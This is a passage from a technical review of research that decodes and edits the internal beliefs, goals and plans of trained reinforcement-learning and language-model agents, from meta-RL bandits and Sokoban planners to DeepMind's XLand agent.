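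The match shows that carrying the task's identity between trials is enough to explain the behaviour, but not that the agent's memory takes that form. An agent that remembers only "I pulled the left lever and got nothing", and switches, would also average 9.5. In these tasks a single outcome identifies the task, so a belief jumps from 50% to certainty and the agent never has to weigh conflicting evidence. The experiments can't distinguish a belief from a rule such as "repeat what worked, otherwise switch".

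Alver and Precup use their view to explain several failures of meta-trained agents. One agent had learned to make a simulated robot run forwards but could not make it run backwards, even with further experience. This is expected if the memory only estimates which familiar task the agent is in, because running backwards was not one of them. They suggest that the view applies to any agent with a memory, which would include AdA. But their experiments used LSTM agents with only two possible tasks, while AdA trained on billions.

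In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) looked for beliefs inside recurrent agents more directly. They measured the mutual information between an agent's memory and the correct belief, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They computed the belief exactly in simple environments and approximated it in continuous ones with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a collection of possible states. A high score doesn't show that the agent has computed the belief, because a memory that only recorded the full history of actions and observations would also score high.

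### Agents trained to predict what comes next

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) asked whether a different training objective would produce more compact memories. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* compared two agents with nearly the same architecture. Both had a recurrent network followed by a bottleneck, a narrow layer that all information had to pass through to reach the policy. The conventional agent learned from reward alone. In the predictive agent, the recurrent network and bottleneck learned to predict the next observation and reward, and only the policy was trained with reinforcement learning. A further penalty discouraged the bottleneck from carrying unnecessary detail.

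The researchers ran the simulation test in both directions on six classes of task. Three were bandits, one with fixed payouts, one with payouts that changed over time, and one with an "oracle" lever. Two were versions of a task called Tiger, one of which has a tiger that moves. In Tiger, the agent chooses between a door that hides a treasure worth 10 points and a door that hides a tiger, which makes it lose 100. It can also give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, but what it hears may be wrong. In the sixth class, a cart had to find a hidden goal on a track.

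Unlike Alver and Precup's tasks, Tiger requires graded beliefs, because the best action depends on how strong the agent's evidence is. Suppose listening is right 80% of the time and the tiger stays where it is. After one sound from the left, the tiger is on the left with 80% probability, and opening the right-hand door yields an average reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. After two sounds from the left, the probability is about 94%, and the same action yields about +3.5 on average.

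Both agents approached the best possible score on most tasks, but their internal states differed. The predictive agent's bottleneck was consistently closer to the ideal belief, mainly when the researchers translated from the ideal agent to the network. The recurrent layers of both agents stayed far from the ideal, so even the predictive agent had a compact belief only in the layer designed to hold one.

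The predictive agent also scored better when gathering information was difficult. In the oracle bandit, one of ten ordinary levers paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. An eleventh lever, the oracle, paid at most 1, but its payout identified the valuable lever (0.3 meant lever 3). The predictive agent learned to pull the oracle lever and then the one it indicated. The conventional agent learned to pull the oracle lever but did not consistently pull the indicated lever afterward.

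Kuo and colleagues tested which part of the training helped. Removing the penalty on extra detail made the bottleneck match the ideal belief less closely in most tasks. Letting the policy's reward signal also train the memory did not improve the match. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from prediction.

The evidence that better beliefs improve generalisation is weaker. After training on the moving tiger with 70% reliable listening, the predictive agent averaged about −16 on a version with 80% reliability, and the conventional agent averaged −26. But the conventional agent had apparently failed to master the version it trained on, so its lower score may reflect that failure rather than worse generalisation.

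AdA falls between these two agents because it learned to predict its rewards, values and actions but not its observations. This training might encourage a belief about the hidden rules or only about how well the agent is doing, and the results from the smaller agents are not enough to determine which.

### A Transformer that prepares its memories in advance

AdA's memory is a Transformer, whereas all the networks discussed so far in this section are recurrent. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) analysed a small three-layer Transformer. Given a record of another agent exploring an unfamiliar maze, followed by a query with its own current location, the model had to choose the best action.

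The researchers trained the network by supervised learning, adjusting its weights to make the correct action more probable. Unlike AdA, it neither chose how to explore nor learned from rewards. A list of ten numbers represented each location, and the lists were new in every test maze, so the network could not recognise places from training.

One set of tasks used an open five-by-five grid with a hidden reward. The network usually did nearly as well as possible once the record included a single encounter with the reward. It also took shortcuts in over 60% of test simulations, often through locations that were not in the record, compared with 2% for a random policy. The other set used branching mazes. The test maze had 127 locations in seven levels, and each junction led to one location above and two below.

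#### Looking for familiar algorithms

Reinforcement learning researchers usually distinguish model-free methods, which learn the value of each location or action, from model-based methods, which plan a route using knowledge of where actions lead. Fang and Rajan looked for signs of both.

To test for model-free learning, they fitted linear probes to decode the value of the agent's current location. The probes worked well in the open grid, but worked better with value defined by straight-line distance to the reward than by the moves the agent could actually make. The apparent value signal therefore seemed to reflect mainly position. In the branching maze, the probes decoded value reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a distance to guide the agent from elsewhere.

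To study planning, the researchers tested which memories affected the network's choice of action. They blocked the query from attending to any memory of a given location, then measured how much worse the choice became. A planner that works out a route when it has to act needs information about the locations along the way, but the network could still choose correctly without attending to memories of them. Unlike the lookup records from the Capture the Flag agent, this experiment tested whether the lookups affected the choice.

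#### What the network did instead

The results suggest that in the open grid, the network built a map and calculated a direction. By the second layer, position and the angle to the reward had become easy to decode. Blocking that layer's access to memories near the current location or the reward harmed performance, so the network probably compared the two positions there. It then chose an action in roughly the right direction.

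The agent needs more than a direction in the branching maze. The best action almost everywhere is to go up a level. The agent has to choose the correct branch below only at the six junctions between the top of the maze and the reward. The network seems to have learned to go up by default and to mark the memories that belong to the route down to the reward.

For example, suppose the record includes a move from a junction's right-hand branch up to the junction. Researchers can decode from the stored memory that this move lies on the route to the reward and that the reverse move is "go right". If the agent is later at that junction, it can look up the memory and read off the action without reconstructing the rest of the route.

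The researchers tested this account by restricting which memories the query could attend to in the last layer. The agent still chose correctly when the query could attend only to memories involving the current location. Of these, the memories on the route were enough, whether the recorded move went towards the reward or away from it, but performance fell when only memories off the route were available. The markings became decodable first near the reward and at the far end of the route, and later in between, which suggests that the network joins up the route over several layers.

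Fang and Rajan conclude that the network's method is neither model-free nor model-based in the standard sense. This seems fair for the open grid, but for the branching maze it depends on what counts as planning. In the maze, the network links recorded moves backwards from the reward, much as a planner does, but it does this while processing the record, before it reaches the query. The experiment that blocked the query's access to intermediate memories therefore rules out working through the whole route at the moment of choice, but not planning in advance, because the network could already have written a plan into other memories.

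The main analysis covers the best-performing of five trained networks, and two kinds of maze produced different methods. Neither method is likely to be one that every Transformer learns.

### What a Transformer can learn and what a trained one has learned

In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) address the broader question of which learning algorithms a Transformer can carry out. They describe an interactive learner by its state, the rule that updates the state and the rule that chooses the next action. They then construct Transformers that approximate several such algorithms for a limited number of steps and calculate how much reward the approximation loses. In experiments, Transformers learned to carry out three representative algorithms from examples of them.

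These results make it plausible that AdA's network could implement an effective learning algorithm, but they don't identify the one it uses. Wu and colleagues also trained models from rewards alone, without supplying the correct actions or internal states. The models' decisions depended on how closely the rewards for intermediate steps matched the final outcome. The algorithm an agent learns therefore depends on its training as well as on what its architecture allows.

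Supervised training can favour a different kind of exploration. If a network learns to predict the best action from incomplete evidence, its most accurate output gives each action the probability that it is best. An agent that selects actions with those probabilities is doing posterior sampling. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) tests this idea empirically on Transformers trained on records of actions and rewards labelled with the best action.

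In the oracle bandit, the oracle lever always gives less reward than the valuable lever, so it is never the best action for an agent that already knows which lever is valuable. A perfect posterior sampler would never pull it, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent pulls it first because the information is worth more than the lost reward. Results from networks trained on correct actions therefore can't show whether an agent trained on reward, such as AdA, explores to gain information.

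### Applying the methods to AdA

The argument that meta-training leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour holds only if the network can represent the best policy and training finds it. Mikulik and colleagues caution that one or both conditions may fail in more complex cases. They probably fail for AdA, which kept improving with larger networks and longer memories and sometimes repeated an unrewarded choice for several trials.

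Calculating the ideal policy is also impractical for most XLand tasks, but some hand-authored tasks are simple enough that at least the ideal belief can be calculated. In 3 Spheres Jumbled, an agent that has tried spheres A and B without success should conclude that C is the right one. As with the coin, the order of the evidence should not affect the belief.

A Transformer stores its past steps in sequence, so AdA's entire memory would differ between the two orders even if AdA had inferred the same answer. It would be better to compare the final layer's output at the start of the third trial, just before AdA chooses where to go. If a probe trained on one order could decode "C is the right sphere" equally well after the other, AdA would have inferred the same answer from different histories.

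The simulation test could help even without an ideal solution, because the agents it compares don't have to be optimal. Researchers could write one simple agent that tries spheres in a fixed order and another that remembers every failure, then choose the first spheres themselves and test which agent better matches AdA's states and actions.

AdA's image input is a further obstacle. A network that predicts coin flips receives little besides the evidence it has to remember, so a few components describe most of its activity. AdA's activity also has to reflect its position, its view of the terrain and the object it is carrying. The largest components would probably describe those, and a method that discards the rest could miss a small but important signal about a hidden rule. Probes for specific rules would be more suitable, with controls for the agent's location and view. *Deep RL Needs Deep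 Behavior Analysis* (2025) decodes agents' recurrent memories and analyses their behaviour in detail in ForageWorld, a world with predators and food that runs out. It also tests how far into the future an agent's states can predict.

The finding about prepared memories may be the most useful for AdA, though the methods for solving mazes are unlikely to carry over. If AdA attends to the end of its last trial before choosing two objects, it may be retrieving either what happened then or a conclusion it built up over several trials and stored there.

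Blocking attention could help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose AdA fails with objects A and B in the first trial and doesn't touch them in the second. At the start of the third, researchers could block its attention to the first trial. If AdA became likely to try A and B again, it must have relied on retrieving that failure directly. If it still avoided them, but a comparison agent that had never seen the failure did not, the information must have passed into later memories. Repeating the experiment while also blocking parts of the second trial would show where AdA had stored the information.

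## Changing goals and plans inside trained agents (2023–2026)

Stooke and colleagues decoded goal-related information from the 2021 XLand agent but changed none of its activations, so they could not show that the agent used this information. Since 2023, researchers have altered targets, routes and maps inside the trained networks of smaller or openly available agents and recorded what the agents did next.

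### A target that researchers could move

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network from earlier research on goal misgeneralisation. The network has 3.5 million weights and takes an image of the whole maze as input, with a piece of cheese marking the goal. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five corner, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

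In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes divide, the researchers used three distances to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese just behind a wall attracts the network even if the path to it is long.

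About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid laid out like the maze. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels in which a patch of high activity followed the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Both replacements disturb the network, but only the first gives it a false location, so the difference is good evidence that the network uses these channels to locate the cheese. The 40% understates the effect, because a new location often calls for the same first move.

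The researchers also redirected the network with a much smaller edit, setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high, hand-tuned value. The network then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner.

The researchers scored these edits by the average probability, per step, that the network would walk straight to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the score was 0.647 for one edited channel and 0.695 for all 11. These are per-step probabilities rather than success rates, so at 0.647, a direct ten-step walk has a probability of 0.647¹⁰, or about 1%, although the network may still arrive after some wasted moves. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also encode the cheese's location outside those 11 channels.

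Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but another of their experiments suggests a narrower description. They recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector measured how strongly the cheese attracted the network, adding it should have increased the attraction. Subtracting it was often equivalent to hiding the cheese, so the vector seems to encode where the cheese is, and the attraction to cheese may lie in the weights that use this information. Editing the channels changed where the network looked for cheese, but did not make it look for anything else.

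### Routes that researchers could redirect

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The aim never changes, but each level needs a different sequence of moves, so researchers have used the game to look for plans in trained agents.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) analysed an agent trained for 250 million steps on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. The agent had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. Its network has three recurrent layers, each storing 32 numbers per square, and runs all three layers three times before each move.

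The researchers looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. They took the correct answers from the agent's later actions. Linear probes that received only the 32 numbers for one square predicted both facts far better than similar probes that received the board itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows matched its later behaviour increasingly well, although the board had not changed.

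To find out whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally took the short route. At every step, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the pattern for the first turn of the long route until the agent had made that turn. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. One set of 200 levels tested the agent's own path, and another tested the path of a box. The table gives the success rates for these patterns and for random patterns of similar size.

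| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe pattern | Agent's path, random pattern | Box's path, probe pattern | Box's path, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random patterns sent the agent the long way surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between patterns. The effect of the decoded information is therefore the difference between the columns. This difference is smallest for box paths in the first layer.

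The strongest part of this evidence is that after the researchers ruled out one route and supplied the first turn of another, the agent worked out the remaining moves itself. A network that had only learned a separate response to each situation would be unlikely to do this. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different game, Mini PacMan, and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network.

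### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed another network of the same design and found they could read its plans without a probe. Of its 96 channels, 59 mark future moves. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

The researchers erased what these 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

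The researchers then traced how the weights fill these channels. Suppose a box stands a few squares to the left of a target.

1. Weights that read the image put a "right" mark on the box's square and another beside the target.
2. Further weights extend both marks a square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until they meet. If the way ahead is blocked, the route can turn.
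3. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another route can develop.
4. If a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by changing the weights. When they removed the connections that let "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

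One of their findings shows that an agent can have a preference without any record of it. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so it learned to favour short routes. Its path channels do not measure length, however. The agent takes short routes because their two ends meet first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths. A probe for "this route is too long" could find nothing in these channels, even though the agent behaves as if it were counting steps.

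The researchers also compared path channels with probes as ways to control the agent. They tried to change its next action on 10,000 moves.

| What they edited | Channels | Probe patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Future box moves | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Future agent moves | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal" representation, because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. For the agent's moves, the gap supports this conclusion. For box moves, the gap is no larger than the uncertainty in the two figures, and Bush and colleagues redirected their agent with probe patterns alone. A fairer conclusion is that a probe can find the signal a network uses but may mix it with other signals.

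They also argue that the network settles whether "mesa-optimisers" exist, meaning trained systems that pursue an objective of their own by internal search. The evidence for internal search is very strong, but the evidence that the network contains an objective is weaker, because its aim of putting boxes on targets may consist only of the weights that start routes at the targets. None of the edits described here gave the agent a different aim, and in Bush and colleagues' successful runs the boxes still ended up on their targets.

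### An agent whose goal probes could not find

One researcher tried to change the goal of an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent must gather resources, make tools and survive, and it earns reward for completing a list of achievements. It has about five million weights and, like AdA, a Transformer memory.

The researcher trained linear probes to predict which of several goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's observations, because the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make it obvious what to do next. Adding the patterns the probes had learned to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

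Changing the weights worked much better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further, each with a single new reward, such as one for killing cows, and then transplanted some of a copy's weights into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original to do as well as the copy at the new task.

The researcher tentatively suggests that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, such as approaching coal when it sees coal, and that the transplant strengthens one of them. On this view, the agent has no general ability to reason towards goals that someone could redirect to a new one. The results fit this explanation, but they don't show that the goal was stored in those weights beforehand, because the transplanted weights had learned from the new reward. Their success shows only that a small change was enough.

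The probes also do not prove that the activations contain no goal. When an observation reveals what the agent will do, a probe on the observation and a probe on a stored goal will predict it equally well. A better test would use moments when the observation leaves the choice open, such as when coal and a cow are equally far away. If the activations predicted the agent's choice at those moments and the observation did not, the activations would contain information about the choice that the observation lacks.

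### When a goal is separable

A goal is separable if researchers can change it without damaging the agent's skills, so that the agent uses the same skills to pursue the new goal. The three agents get different results on this test.

| Agent | What differed between training episodes | What edits to activations changed | What they did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | The maze and the cheese's place in one corner | Where the network went | What it looked for |
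| Sokoban agents | The positions of boxes, targets and walls | The route | The aim, which nobody tried to change |
| Craftax agent | The surroundings, but not the list of achievements | No goal | The objective, which changed only when the weights did |

A possible explanation is that training makes a network represent something separately only if it varies and the network needs it. The cheese moved, so the maze network had to locate it. The rewards in Craftax were the same in every episode, so training could build them into the weights as fixed responses. The agents' architectures may also matter. The maze and Sokoban networks store their activations in grids that match the board, which makes a recorded location easy to find and edit. Three agents are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

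If the explanation is right, agents that receive a different goal each time should have a more separable goal. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) supports this with research on robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless words, then edited one layer, for example by inserting the average activity recorded under the real instruction. In scenes that offered several tasks, four different models again carried out the chosen one. However, the researchers did not test whether such an edit could override a competing instruction.

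The 2021 XLand agent resembles these robots because it receives its goal as a separate input, and that goal changed from episode to episode in training. Its goal embedding is separable by design, and replacing the goal partway through an episode changed the agent's behavior. It is unknown whether researchers could still change the goal by itself after the GOAT module has combined it with the scene.

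An agent's separable goal can also differ from the one its designers intended. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes agents whose networks represent places and goals in the same form, so a place can resemble the goal more or less closely. The agents headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. When the researchers made the representation of one patch of the environment match the goal's, the agents often detoured into it, including on runs that ended at the true goal.

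### A language model in generated grids

Language-model agents receive their goals as text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, in procedurally generated grids. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open rooms to mazes. On each turn, the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly and chose one move towards a goal square.

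The model made more mistakes on larger and denser grids, but it did no worse when the researchers rotated or reflected the grids. It fetched a key to unlock a door in every trial. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still collected it in 17% of trials. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text. If so, the goal in its instructions competes with associations it learned in training.

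#### The decoded map

The researchers next tried to decode the contents of any given grid square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A small neural network probe was about 70% accurate. Its best result was 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurred. They placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, but showed walls poorly.

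Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. The model's moves matched one of these 82.5% of the time. Of its moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map. They infer that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

But the real grid explains the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map does. The researchers' percentages correspond to roughly the following counts.

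| Per 1,000 moves | 7 by 7 grids | 15 by 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Best only on the decoded map | 13 | 128 |
| Best only on the real grid | 86 | 131 |

If the model had been acting on the decoded map, the first row should have the larger numbers. Probe errors probably explain much of the mismatch on small grids. On large grids, even a map with random errors would make some mistakes look correct, so the share of mistakes that the decoded map "explains" needs to be compared with the share for such a map. Allowing for several possible positions of the agent and the goal raised the match above that for the real grid, but it also gives every move more chances to count as correct.

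#### What reasoning changed

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while accuracy in decoding the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode before the reasoning, but even then the probe got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because moves along a corridor repeat.

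Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad map of the grid to the choice of a move. But the map may not have disappeared. They decoded activations at only a few positions in the text, and a Transformer can still use information from earlier positions. By the end of its reasoning, the model may not have needed a copy of the map at the last positions.

#### Why editing one layer did nothing

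To test for causal effects, the researchers made pairs of seven-by-seven grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. They ran the model on one grid with activations inserted from the other. Replacing activations in one layer at a time did not change the chosen move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers at once did change it, although the paper's main text limits this to the positions that describe the grid and the one just before the answer. The move never changed in 144 control runs, where the two grids had the same best move.

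The all-layer result provides little evidence about where the model stores its map, because replacing every layer's activity for the text describing the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. The single-layer failures are more informative. They include the positions from which the researchers had decoded the map, yet changing one layer's version of the map there had no effect on the next move.

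Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a similar pattern in two other language models. Replacing the activity in one layer had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it in all the remaining layers. Adding a fixed pattern to one layer did steer the models, but the pattern had to be far larger than any ordinary change. It was 77 times the typical difference between the two natural states in one model and 26 times in the other. Edits of that size can produce the desired answer without recreating the state in which the model normally gives it. The same caution applies to the maze network, where researchers tuned the value of the edited activation by hand.

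The model could see the whole grid in all these decoding experiments, so the results do not cover beliefs about hidden parts of a world, whereas an XLand agent has to remember what is out of view. Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding parts of the grid, but GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps and walked towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, did much the same, though more recent models may do better.

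### DeepMind's later agents

DeepMind has also moved to agents that use language models. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduced an agent for 3D virtual worlds that combines the company's earlier instruction-following agent, SIMA, with its Gemini models. According to eWeek's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 Brings Gemini Into 3D Games*, DeepMind's researchers demonstrated the agent's reasoning to reporters in a series of controlled tests. Such tests provide behavioural evidence, as do the hand-authored tasks in XLand. DeepMind offered SIMA 2 as a limited research preview and invited selected academics and developers to test it, but decoding or editing its activations would require deeper access.

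The worlds may become harder to use for this kind of research. On 27 October 2026, DeepMind announced Genie 4, a model that generates interactive scenes from a written prompt, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. DeepMind says such worlds could train agents like SIMA, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*. A scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, the length of one episode in XLand 1.0.

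XLand's simulator supplies the labels that researchers need to fit a probe. Scenes that a neural network generates as images may lack these labels, and researchers would then have to infer them from the images. An agent trained in such scenes would encounter far more variety than in XLand, but its activations would be harder to decode.

### Which tests would work on an XLand agent

If researchers had the 2021 XLand agent's weights and a working copy of XLand, they could run most of the experiments on activations and weights, but not those that depend on a grid.

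| Experiment | Could it work on the 2021 XLand agent? |
|---|---|
| Swapping activations between two situations, as in the maze | Yes |
| Adding a probe's pattern to activations, as in Sokoban | Yes, with random patterns of the same size for comparison |
| Transplanting weights from a retrained copy, as in Craftax | Yes |
| Comparing moves with the best moves on a decoded map | Only in tasks simple enough for researchers to calculate the best move |
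| Editing the plan for one square | No, because the agent's memory has no grid |
| Tracing a whole planning procedure through the weights | Probably only with a simpler world and network |

The GOAT module is well suited to swap experiments because its attention query carries the goal, while the stored items it searches come from memory. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between replacing a query, which changes what a network looks for, and replacing the stored items, which changes what it finds. Researchers could give the agent the goal of being near the purple sphere, but insert the query from a run with the yellow sphere as the goal. If the agent went to the yellow sphere, the query alone would be enough to redirect it. They could also keep the original query and insert stored items from a moment when the purple sphere was on the agent's other side. An agent that relies on those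 items to find the sphere should then turn the wrong way.

Copying weights from the retrained agent into the original could help explain how the agent learned to lure a co-player onto a floor after a little extra training. If copying a few hundred weights gave the original the same ability, the extra training probably strengthened a habit the agent already had.

Researchers could push the GOAT output towards its state for reward to see whether the agent stops searching. The results of Shih and colleagues suggest that this push should be no larger than the change that occurs when the agent actually reaches its goal.

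Plans would be harder to test. The 2021 agent's memory output has no fixed place for each part of the world, so researchers could not mark one patch of ground as "never", as Bush and colleagues did. They could instead build a world with two ramps to the same ledge, fit a probe to predict which ramp the agent will take, and add the pattern for the other ramp before the agent sets off. If the agent changed ramps and still reached the ledge, it would have represented its route in advance and used that representation. If it did not, it might have no plan or might store one in a form that the probe missed.
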